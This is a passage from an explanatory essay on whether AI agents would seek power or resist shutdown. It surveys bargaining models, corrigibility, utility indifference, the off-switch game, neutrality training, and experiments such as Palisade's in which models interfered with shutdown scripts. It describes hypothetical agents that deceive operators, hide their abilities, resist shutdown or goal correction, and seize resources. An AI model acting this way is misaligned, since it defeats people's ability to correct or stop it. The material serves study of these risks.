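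A settlement can also fail because power is shifting. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of winning now but will have a 90% chance in five years. If people attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 80% = 72% of resources. If they wait, the AI can demand at least 72%, leaving them at most 28%. The AI could promise to demand less, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger. People therefore have a reason to attack early, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to hide its abilities or attack first. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems should have no right to improve or copy themselves freely, because either could shift the balance of power quickly.

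Growth from trade can ease this problem. If working with the AI would multiply total resources by more than about 2.6, a 28% share later would be worth more than 72% of today's total. But rights to trade and own property would also let AI systems become rich, and they could spend their wealth on weapons, influence or research into more capable AI. Salib and Goldstein accept that this is a serious concern and suggest that AI systems should keep their rights only while they don't use their wealth to become better able to harm people. They also argue that a system able to win a war won't start one if peace is worth more to it.

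### When people have nothing left to sell

All these bargains work only if people can give the AI something it couldn't get more easily by force. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing to offer. Trade in land or computers lasts only until the AI has bought what it wants, so in the long run people would have to sell their labour.

An AI could gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at every job. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires her anyway, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves. Economists say that Betty has a *comparative advantage* in preparing tax returns. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could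 use all its chips to look for primes.

This works only if people don't use up the resource the AI is shortest of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can employ them without losing any chips. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein write that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage shows that an AI can do better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that it does better by trading with them than by robbing them. Suppose the AI would gain 2 units a year from a worker's labour, after wages, and 10 from taking the land and energy the worker uses. Taking them would gain it 8 units a year more than trading, minus whatever it used up in taking them. This problem applies whatever the AI is short of, since an AI that was short of chips, for example,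 could use the land and energy to make more.

Even an AI that was sure to win a war would have a reason to make a deal if fighting was destructive. In the earlier example, it would get 80% of resources by fighting, so it could leave people up to 20% and be no worse off. If it could win without destroying anything, it would have no reason to leave them any. Greater capability can therefore undermine a bargain by making victory more likely or less destructive, as it does for Tarsney's agents with near-absolute power within reach.

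People might still deter such an agent by making a takeover worth less to it. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would automatically destroy resources an AI valued if it took over, like the Soviet "dead hand" designed to launch nuclear weapons after the country's leaders had died. But the system would have to survive a superintelligent agent's attempts to disable it, and it might go off by accident.

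### Agents that avoid gambles

The third agent in the first table is *risk-averse* about resources. It would rather have one unit for certain than a 94% chance of a million. Designers could try to train this attitude into AI systems without having to teach them much about human values.

Risk aversion protects people only if cooperation gives the agent something to lose. If the third agent got a thousandth of a unit for cooperating, its utility would be about 0.019, and it would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above about 1.9%. Designers who rely on risk aversion therefore have a reason to pay their systems, or at least to let them achieve some of their goals.

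Cooperation also has to be safe for the agent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people will delete it even if it cooperates. Its expected utility from cooperating falls from 0.95 to 0.76, so it would now attempt a takeover that has an 80% chance of success. A cautious agent that doesn't trust people may see controlling them as safer.

If the agent's chance of successfully taking power rose to 99%, risk aversion alone wouldn't stop it, though a small concern for people would. Designers would also find it hard to check that they had made the agent risk-averse. They can test how it chooses between small gambles, but they can't offer it a real chance to multiply its resources by a million. An agent that turns down every gamble in testing might have a utility function that levels off for small amounts and rises again for very large ones.

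### What people could lose

An agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Bales distinguishes *power over* other people, which is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, from *power to* do things. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more as a result, and the cured patients can do more too. Claims about instrumental convergence are mainly about power to do things, so they don't by themselves imply that people would lose power.

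One side gains power at the other's expense when both depend on something scarce. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy to finish both projects, each has a reason to take energy from the other. Similarly, the pi agent leaves the city with less energy if it diverts the city's supply, but not if it builds its own solar panels on land nobody wants.

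Bales describes three ways in which people could lose power to AI systems:

- *Domination.* AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach has power over the players too, but with their consent and for their benefit.
- *Incapacitation.* People can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- *Disenfranchisement.* Humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

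An AI system has two reasons to dominate people: to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. Both may apply only within a limited range of ability, which Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weaker system couldn't control people, while a much stronger one might not need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Even within that range, a system might do better by paying people than by forcing them, because people could retaliate with the AI systems they still controlled or form alliances with rival ones.

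Even beyond the Goldilocks zone, an agent could incapacitate people without wanting to control them, by taking the resources they need. Bales thinks this is most likely if the agent's goal covers long periods and large scales, such as making as much money as possible with no time limit. A system that only has to give good advice on one share purchase within the next minute would have little use for those resources. But many systems with modest goals could together use up what people need.

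Some of these losses would be far worse than others. If an AI system hired most of the world's workers on good terms, it would have great power over them, but they might live better than before. A system that aimed only to prevent interference might keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Neither case has to involve incapacitation, and neither is clearly a catastrophe.

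Disenfranchisement is closest to the disempowerment in the risk argument, and it too has milder forms. Bales imagines that people keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and decide what happens there. The systems might leave people the Earth because they care slightly about them, or because people have weapons that would inflict too many losses on the systems if they tried to take it. People would have no say in almost everything civilisation went on to do. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends partly on what the AI systems did with the galaxy, and Bales leaves the question open.

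## Would such an agent allow itself to be switched off?

People could prevent many of these losses by switching an agent off once it began to cause them, but the pi agent has a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose it will calculate 100 trillion decimals this year if it keeps running and none if its operators switch it off, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that they will. It expects to calculate 70 trillion decimals on average if it does nothing, so it would be willing to give up almost 30 trillion to put the switch out of their reach. Any agent that expects to achieve more of its goal if it keeps running than if it is switched off has a similar reason.

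The *shutdown problem* is the problem of designing a useful agent that neither prevents nor causes the use of its off switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied it as a small model of a broader property. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and stays correctable as it changes. For the off switch alone, they ask for a utility function with these effects:

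- The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause one.
- It builds other agents, or rewrites itself, only in ways that preserve obedience to the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An ordinary chess program can't reason about its shutdown button, so it doesn't pose this problem. A more capable agent might, because it could consider disabling the shutdown code, talking its programmers out of pressing the button, or building a second agent without one. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception would help, because an agent that still gained from misleading people would look for methods that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

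### Rewarding the agent for shutting down

Designers could instead give the agent some utility for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Suppose the pi agent expects 90 units of utility if nobody presses it, and gets a fixed amount c for shutting down if somebody does. The agent can also give up decimals worth 2 units to reassure its operators with lies, or to alarm them.

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
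|---|---|---|
| Leave the operators alone | 30% | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3c |
| Reassure them with lies | 10% | 0.9 × 88 + 0.1c |
| Alarm them | 50% | 0.5 × 88 + 0.5c |

The agent does better by lying to the operators than by leaving them alone if c is below 81, and better by alarming them than by leaving them alone if c is above 95. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They point out that an agent with too large a reward for shutting down, and no access to its own shutdown button, might deliberately cause harm to get people to press it.

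Setting c to 90 works in this example only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If it finds cheaper electricity and comes to expect 150, it has a reason to lie again. The safe range for c also narrows as the agent loses less by manipulation. If lying or raising an alarm lost the agent 0.1 units instead of 2, c would have to be between about 89.6 and 90.3.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose instead to make shutdown the agent's final goal and have it do useful work in order to be switched off. If such an agent worked out how to escape people's control, it would shut down rather than harm anyone, so the design also works as a tripwire. Goldstein and Robinson think the danger of the agent manipulating people into switching it off is not so serious. An agent that could reach its own shutdown button would have no need to threaten anyone, but people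 would have to keep the button out of its reach to get any work from it, and threats would then be useful to the agent.

### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already suggested a different approach, which was to make the agent indifferent to its own destruction. Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A superintelligent agent without this indifference would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

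Soares and colleagues test a version of this idea in which the extra utility the agent receives for shutting down adjusts automatically. Let N be the agent's utility from its normal goal and S its utility from a safe shutdown.

U = N if nobody presses the button

U = S + f if somebody does

f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody does)

If the agent expects 90 from its normal goal and 5 from shutting down, f is 85, so it expects 90 whether or not the button is pressed. If the value it expects from its normal goal rises to 150, f rises to 145. The agent therefore won't give up even a hundredth of a unit to change the chance of a press. After a press, it will shut down, because its actions can no longer change f but can still increase S.

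This agent has no incentive to make sure that the things it builds can be stopped. Suppose it is writing software for the machines that will build its new data centre, and including a stop command would lower its utility by 0.1 units. If the machines kept working after someone pressed the shutdown button, S would fall by 1,000.

| Software | Expected N if nobody presses | Expected S if somebody does | f | Total either way |
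|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop command | 89.9 | 5 | 84.9 | 89.9 |
| Without one | 90 | −995 | 1,085 | 90 |

The correction compensates the agent for the whole loss, so it leaves out the command to gain a tenth of a unit.

The agent also has an incentive to get its button pressed whenever the news is bad. In the paper's example, it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent would expect 10 if the button wasn't pressed, and the correction would also give it 10 if the button was pressed. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, although it doesn't affect the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to destructive behaviour whenever its luck was bad,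 so that people would press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They consider the stop command a harder problem, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the method.

Even with a suitable utility function, designers would have to define "shut down". An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it suddenly stopped controlling its machinery. *Human Control* (2023) separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which also requires any subagents to stop. In this model, an agent that obeys still doesn't solve the shutdown problem if people's expected utility is negative.

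### Thornley's theorems

One method's failure doesn't show that every method will fail. Thornley looked for a more general obstacle in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). The agent in this model can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions behind the first theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
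- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- Moving probability between two things it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and reasoning backwards from them.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

Such an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will reliably cause a press if it has the opposite preference. Since it doesn't mind interfering, its options differ only in how likely they make a press, and it wants the result it prefers to be as likely as possible.

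An agent could escape this theorem by having no preference between the two results. Thornley's second theorem also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which makes it very hard to remain without a preference. Suppose the agent is indifferent between shutting down now and running long enough to calculate 90 trillion decimals. It must then prefer running if it expects to calculate 91 trillion, and prefer shutting down if it expects 89 trillion. A useful agent must notice such differences, so it will usually have a reason to interfere one way or the other.

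The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control the button. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward at every step while it runs, and people will switch it off after the present step unless it stops them. With a discount rate of 0.9, all the later steps together are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 units, so the agent will give up as much as 9 units to keep running. With a rate of 0.99, it will give up as much as 99.

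Thorstad accepts the first theorem but argues that it leaves out how being asked to shut down can change an agent's preferences. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it may still drop it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about the harm may come to prefer being off. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike defying a request, and that dislike would violate the sixth assumption.

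This is a good objection to applying the theorem to every agent, but it doesn't help with the pi agent, which learns from the request only that somebody is about to press the button. An off switch matters most when training has given an agent the wrong goal, and in that case the request will work only if the agent has kept some concern for people. Thorstad points out that the dog sometimes disobeys but won't eat its owner, and he thinks an agent that doesn't always do what people want is likewise a long way from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

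Thorstad raises a related objection to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training does not constrain an agent's values in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, and it might generalize what it has learned about shutdown requests in the same way. This is a reason to include such requests in training, as Thornley also recommends. How well this training would generalize to a much more capable agent is an empirical question.

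### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already built a model in which people's decisions give the agent evidence about what they want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but the robot is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always recognises a bad action and stops it, deferring to the person has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is the best option, so the robot has a reason to keep the person's off switch working.

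If the person makes the wrong decision one time in five, they will block some good actions and allow some bad ones:

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

Deferring is still the best option. But suppose the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence | Person's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
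| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

In the last row, the robot overrides the person. It expects to lose more from their mistakes than from its own.

Deferring is better than acting when the bad actions a person would stop matter more than the good ones they would block. With these payoffs and a 20% error rate, the robot defers if its confidence that the action is good is between about 33% and 89%. It switches itself off below that range and acts above it. If the person erred only 1% of the time, the upper limit would rise to about 99.5%. If the error rate stayed at 20% but a bad action had a payoff of −2,000 instead of −20, the robot would switch itself off below about 98% confidence, defer between about 98% and 99.9%, and act only above that. This supports Thorstad's claim that an agent that cares about people should take a warning of catastrophe seriously.

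A robot can be too uncertain about what people want, as well as too certain. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be useful. Designers would have to find the right level of uncertainty, which would change as the robot learned.

If the robot's 95% confidence is well founded, overriding a mistaken person is reasonable. But an error in its design could make it both wrong and confident, and it would then see little reason to let people switch it off when they most needed to.

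### When deferring stops being worthwhile

Neth (2025) gives two reasons in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* why even an uncertain robot might not defer. First, the robot might not value information. Good's theorem about free information covers only expected utility maximisers, so a robot that chooses in some other way might turn information down. Second, it might doubt that it would learn what people really want. If the person would press the switch half the time regardless of whether the action was good, deferring at 60% confidence would be worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. At 95% confidence, deferring would be worth 4.25, less than the 8.5 from acting.

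The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may avoid its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

For example, suppose a robot is about to install a program on a server. Only the robot knows whether the program is old or new, only the person knows whether the server is old or new, and they can't talk. The four combinations are equally likely and have these values:

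| | Old server | New server |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | +10 | −10 |
| New program | −1 | +6 |

If the robot always defers, the person will allow the installation on an old server, where it is worth 4.5 on average, and stop it on a new one, where it would be worth −2 on average. A robot with the new program then gets an average of −0.5 by deferring and 2.5 by installing the program at once. The best joint policy is for the robot to defer only when it has the old program, which raises the overall average from 2.25 to 3.75. Under this policy, the robot will sometimes install the new program on an old server, which the person would have stopped if they had known which program it was.

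In this example, if the robot could tell the person which program it has, it would always defer, and the average would rise to 4. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make a robot defer less.

A more basic difficulty is that the robot may stop being uncertain. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent meant to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect that, if it does something alarming, they can just tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them. It is willing to learn which drug to use, but it doesn't treat its programmers' objections as evidence that its aim is wrong.

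Writers on alignment call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once an agent has learned all it can from people, it can predict that they will press the off switch and has already allowed for their reasons, so the press gives it no new information. If it was 95% sure beforehand that its plan was good, it will still be 95% sure afterwards. Better learning solves the problem only if the agent is learning about the right thing, and people wanted the switch in case it was not.

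### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists people. Its answer requires incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities as well as uncertainty. Thornley's proposal also relies on incomplete preferences, which an agent can have without being vulnerable to money pumps.

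A *trajectory* is everything that happens to an agent until it shuts down. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A pi agent of this kind would prefer more decimals to fewer when comparing one-year runs with each other, or two-year runs with each other. But it would have no preference between any one-year run and any two-year run, and would choose between them at random.

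Thornley proves that, given some other conditions, such an agent is *neutral*. Roughly, this means it never accepts a worse result at each possible shutdown time to make one of those times more likely. For example, suppose an agent is summarising a legal case and may shut down early or late. It could spend some of its time on a script that makes late shutdown more likely, but a neutral agent would not do this, because its summary would be worse whether it shut down early or late.

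| Option | Chance of late shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just do the work | 35% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 75% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script, but a neutral agent doesn't, because writing it would make its work worse whether shutdown came early or late.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to train this behaviour and tried it on simple agents. The agents collect coins in a small grid, where they can press a button to delay shutdown. They play the same grid many times, and the reward for each attempt is:

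λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the attempt, n is the number of earlier attempts with the same length as this one, and k is the number of lengths available. The agent's score is c, the best possible score for that length is m, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two attempts. Choosing it again multiplies the agent's reward by 0.9, while choosing the short one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't tell one attempt from another, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and score as high as it can at both.

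Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the training to neural networks playing in unfamiliar grids, and to language models. They score neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an even split. With two training algorithms, the neural networks scored 0.75 and 0.77 in new grids, compared with 0 for networks with an ordinary reward. Surprisingly, they also collected more of the coins available for the length they had chosen, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the networks with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly stopped the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

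The first language-model results depended partly on the order in which the prompts listed the options. Cullen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with larger models and shuffled options, and updated *Towards shutdownable agents* in October 2026. In the training prompts, a model chose when it would shut down and how good its work would be. After training, four models had neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88 on new tasks, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. When the options had the same shutdown time, the models still almost always chose the better work.

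The next test used choices like the legal summary, which training hadn't covered. The table gives the percentage of answers in which a model made its work worse to delay shutdown. In the low-gain version, doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, neutral training | Low gain, ordinary training | Low gain, neutral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
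| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

Training improved every model's results, but even the best model still gave something up to delay shutdown in about two thirds of its answers on the main test. Added randomness can't fully explain the change, because it would push the figures towards 50% but not below it, and the figures for Qwen and, narrowly, Granite fell below 50%. When an action that affected the shutdown time improved their work at one length without harming it at the other, the models still took it at least 95% of the time.

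### What neutrality costs and what it leaves out

Thorstad objects that people often want an agent to keep going. Suppose a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more and collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral one does so only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand extra coins. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes whether or not they end up in jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely.

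Cullen and colleagues' usefulness score doesn't measure this loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. They acknowledge this, and plan to test Thornley's claim that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too. The size of the loss probably depends on the job. An agent that answers questions in a data centre rarely needs to influence how long it runs. But if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot won't go out of its way to recharge.

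Neutrality also restrains an agent only when interfering with shutdown would set back its work. If the agent can delay shutdown without any such loss, neutrality doesn't determine what it does. And if some action, such as building subagents, might improve its work whenever shutdown came, the agent would take it even if it also made the agent harder to stop. In the discussion below *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of the researchers concedes that neutrality alone doesn't rule this out, but replies that exact copies of the agent would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't sacrifice any of its work to hide its subagents from people, who could then step in. This is little reassurance if the agent could hide them without any sacrifice.

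Thornley intends neutrality as a safeguard against bad goals, so training has to instil it even when it fails to instil good goals. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to teach than human values, because the rule is simple and trainers can see exactly how long each run lasted. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet compared the two. Neutrality may also be easy to train away, like other preference gaps.

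### Would it let people change its goal?

People may prefer to correct an agent's goal instead of switching it off. An expected utility maximiser will usually resist the correction, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser does. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it to resist.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), an agent is instrumentally rational if it adopts suitable means to its ends. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* (Way 2010) defends the view that an agent can satisfy this requirement either by intending the necessary means or by giving up the end. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. According to Southan and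 colleagues, she never fails to pursue a goal she has, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal by Tuesday.

A critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she makes a mistake that day, because she fails to take a necessary step towards a goal she still has. Southan and colleagues answer that keeping a goal differs from other means of achieving it, because once an agent has lost the goal, not achieving it is no longer a failure on the agent's part.

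The critic is right about agents that plan using their present goal. Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips a day for ten days, and people offer to change its goal to making cakes after the first day. Refusing yields 100 paperclips and accepting yields only 10, so the agent refuses. An agent that scored each day by the goal it had that day would have no reason to refuse if it would make ten cakes a day after the change, because it would expect a total score of 100 either way.

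That second agent would be easier to correct, but a commenter in an online discussion of the paper pointed out that it would want to give itself a very easy goal. If it could adopt one that scored 1,000 a day for doing nothing, it would expect a score of 10 + 9 × 1,000 = 9,010 and stop making anything.

In that discussion, Southan accepted that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it, and that an AI system might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The paper's claim is only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, and it doesn't predict what any agent will do. An agent could therefore let people change its goals without being irrational, and developers could try to build one. They would still need a workable design, and the commenter believed that nobody had yet found a satisfactory formal description of an agent indifferent to such changes.

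## Do existing AI systems behave like the agents in the theory?

The pi agent is imaginary, and the closest systems that researchers can test are large language models and agents that use them to decide which code to run or which messages to send. Developers don't write a utility function into these systems, so researchers have to infer from their behaviour whether they have anything like a goal.

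An early attempt to measure goal-directedness made more progress with toy agents than with language models. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call a policy goal-directed if it is more likely to come from pursuing a randomly drawn reward function than from picking actions at random. In small worlds with ten states, goal-directed policies tended to stay put less and reach more states, much as Turner and colleagues' theorems predict. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model, some on a single word fragment of each text and others on all the fragments. Their classifier could tell from the copies how each had been trained, but this doesn't show what goals they had.

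### Are a model's preferences consistent?

If the coherence argument is right, the preferences of more capable models should fit a utility function better. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" would look like indifference rather than a preference.

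They then fitted utilities to the answers, with some random variation:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the first outcome 76% of the time.

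| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | How often preferences among three outcomes form a cycle | Below 1% in the largest models |
| Expected utility | Difference between a lottery's utility and the weighted average for its outcomes | Smaller in more capable models |
| Instrumental value | Whether the utility of an early state matches its chances of leading to good and bad endings | Closer match in larger models |
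| Maximisation | How often the model names its highest-utility option when it answers freely | Above 60% in the largest models |

The first result is impressive, since a system that tossed a coin for every answer would produce cycles 25% of the time. The third result disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models' ratings reflect how one event really leads to another.

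But the forced choice hides preferential gaps, a kind of incoherence that matters here, because a model with a gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album still has to answer "A" or "B". To detect the gap, a researcher would have to add a dollar to the egg and check whether the model still had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues instead measured completeness by how decisively a model answered, and fitted every outcome to one scale.

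The answers also concern imagined situations, and a model can learn from its training text what people tend to say about such situations. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another, and suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. They also calculated that GPT-4o's answers imply trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly. They treat the trade-off as a hidden value. An equally good explanation is that the model's preferences depend on how it is asked about them, in which case no single utility function describes it.

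Another finding by Mazeika and colleagues fits the theory badly. They offered models $1,000 now or a different amount later, and found that larger models' choices followed a hyperbolic curve more closely, as people's often do. Suppose a model values a payment t months away at its amount divided by 1 + 0.1t. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, which it values at $682. If both payments are five years further away, it values them at $143 and $183 and prefers the larger one. It would therefore plan to wait for the $1,500 and change its mind when the time came, so a trader could charge it once to switch to the $1,500 and again to switch back. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether models reverse their choices this way.

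Mazeika and colleagues found that models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, and this didn't change with scale. Larger models disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, with some exceptions. They were also more opposed than smaller models to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. This resembles Häggström's paperclip maximiser, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

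### Wrong goals or inconsistent behaviour?

A system can have neat preferences in a questionnaire and still act erratically on a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' mistakes look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like a lack of any stable goal. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

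Suppose the correct answer is 10. One system always answers 7, so its squared error is 9, and all of it comes from bias. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average squared error is also 9, but all of it comes from variance because its average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the total error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

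Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions usually take longer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the share was also much larger in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, with about the same accuracy.

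The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models, or more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

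This is evidence against expecting a capable model's failures to look like the pi agent's careful plans. But error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while behaviour improves. If total error falls from 100 to 10 and variance's share rises from 50% to 90%, the consistent part of the error falls from 50 to 1 and the inconsistent part falls from 50 to 9.

Developers can also reduce variance by averaging several attempts. Hägele and colleagues found that this divides the variance by the number of attempts and doesn't change the bias. If bias contributes 3 units of error and variance 9, averaging nine attempts cuts the variance to 1 and its share of the total error from 75% to 25%. They point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

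A more important limit is that all of Hägele and colleagues' tasks had clear correct answers. They separate the bias that comes from a model missing its training objective from the bias that comes from training it on the wrong one. They believe their tests contained little of the second kind, and worry that it would dominate in very capable models with badly specified objectives, which are the models the risk argument is mainly about.

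### Shutdown and blackmail

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known test of whether models resist shutdown. They gave models a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems. In an early round, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with that instruction. In a later round with more models, the highest rate of resistance in any condition was 97%.

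The main rival explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which took priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it stopped resisting once the instructions gave shutdown priority. Schlatter and colleagues found that clearer instructions often reduced resistance, but that some models still resisted when explicitly told not to interfere. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

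The result is still relevant despite the ambiguity, because a model that treats finishing the problems as its job, and then removes an obstacle to finishing them, is reasoning like Omohundro's chess robot. But a sentence from the user was enough to change Gemini's behavior, while the chess robot would keep resisting.

Thorstad regards most of the results for twelve of the models as evidence against widespread resistance. He also distinguishes three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will do so unless developers intervene, and that some will do so even when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiment supports the first and makes the second more plausible. It provides little evidence about the third, because the worst outcome that depended on the model's obedience was an unanswered maths problem.

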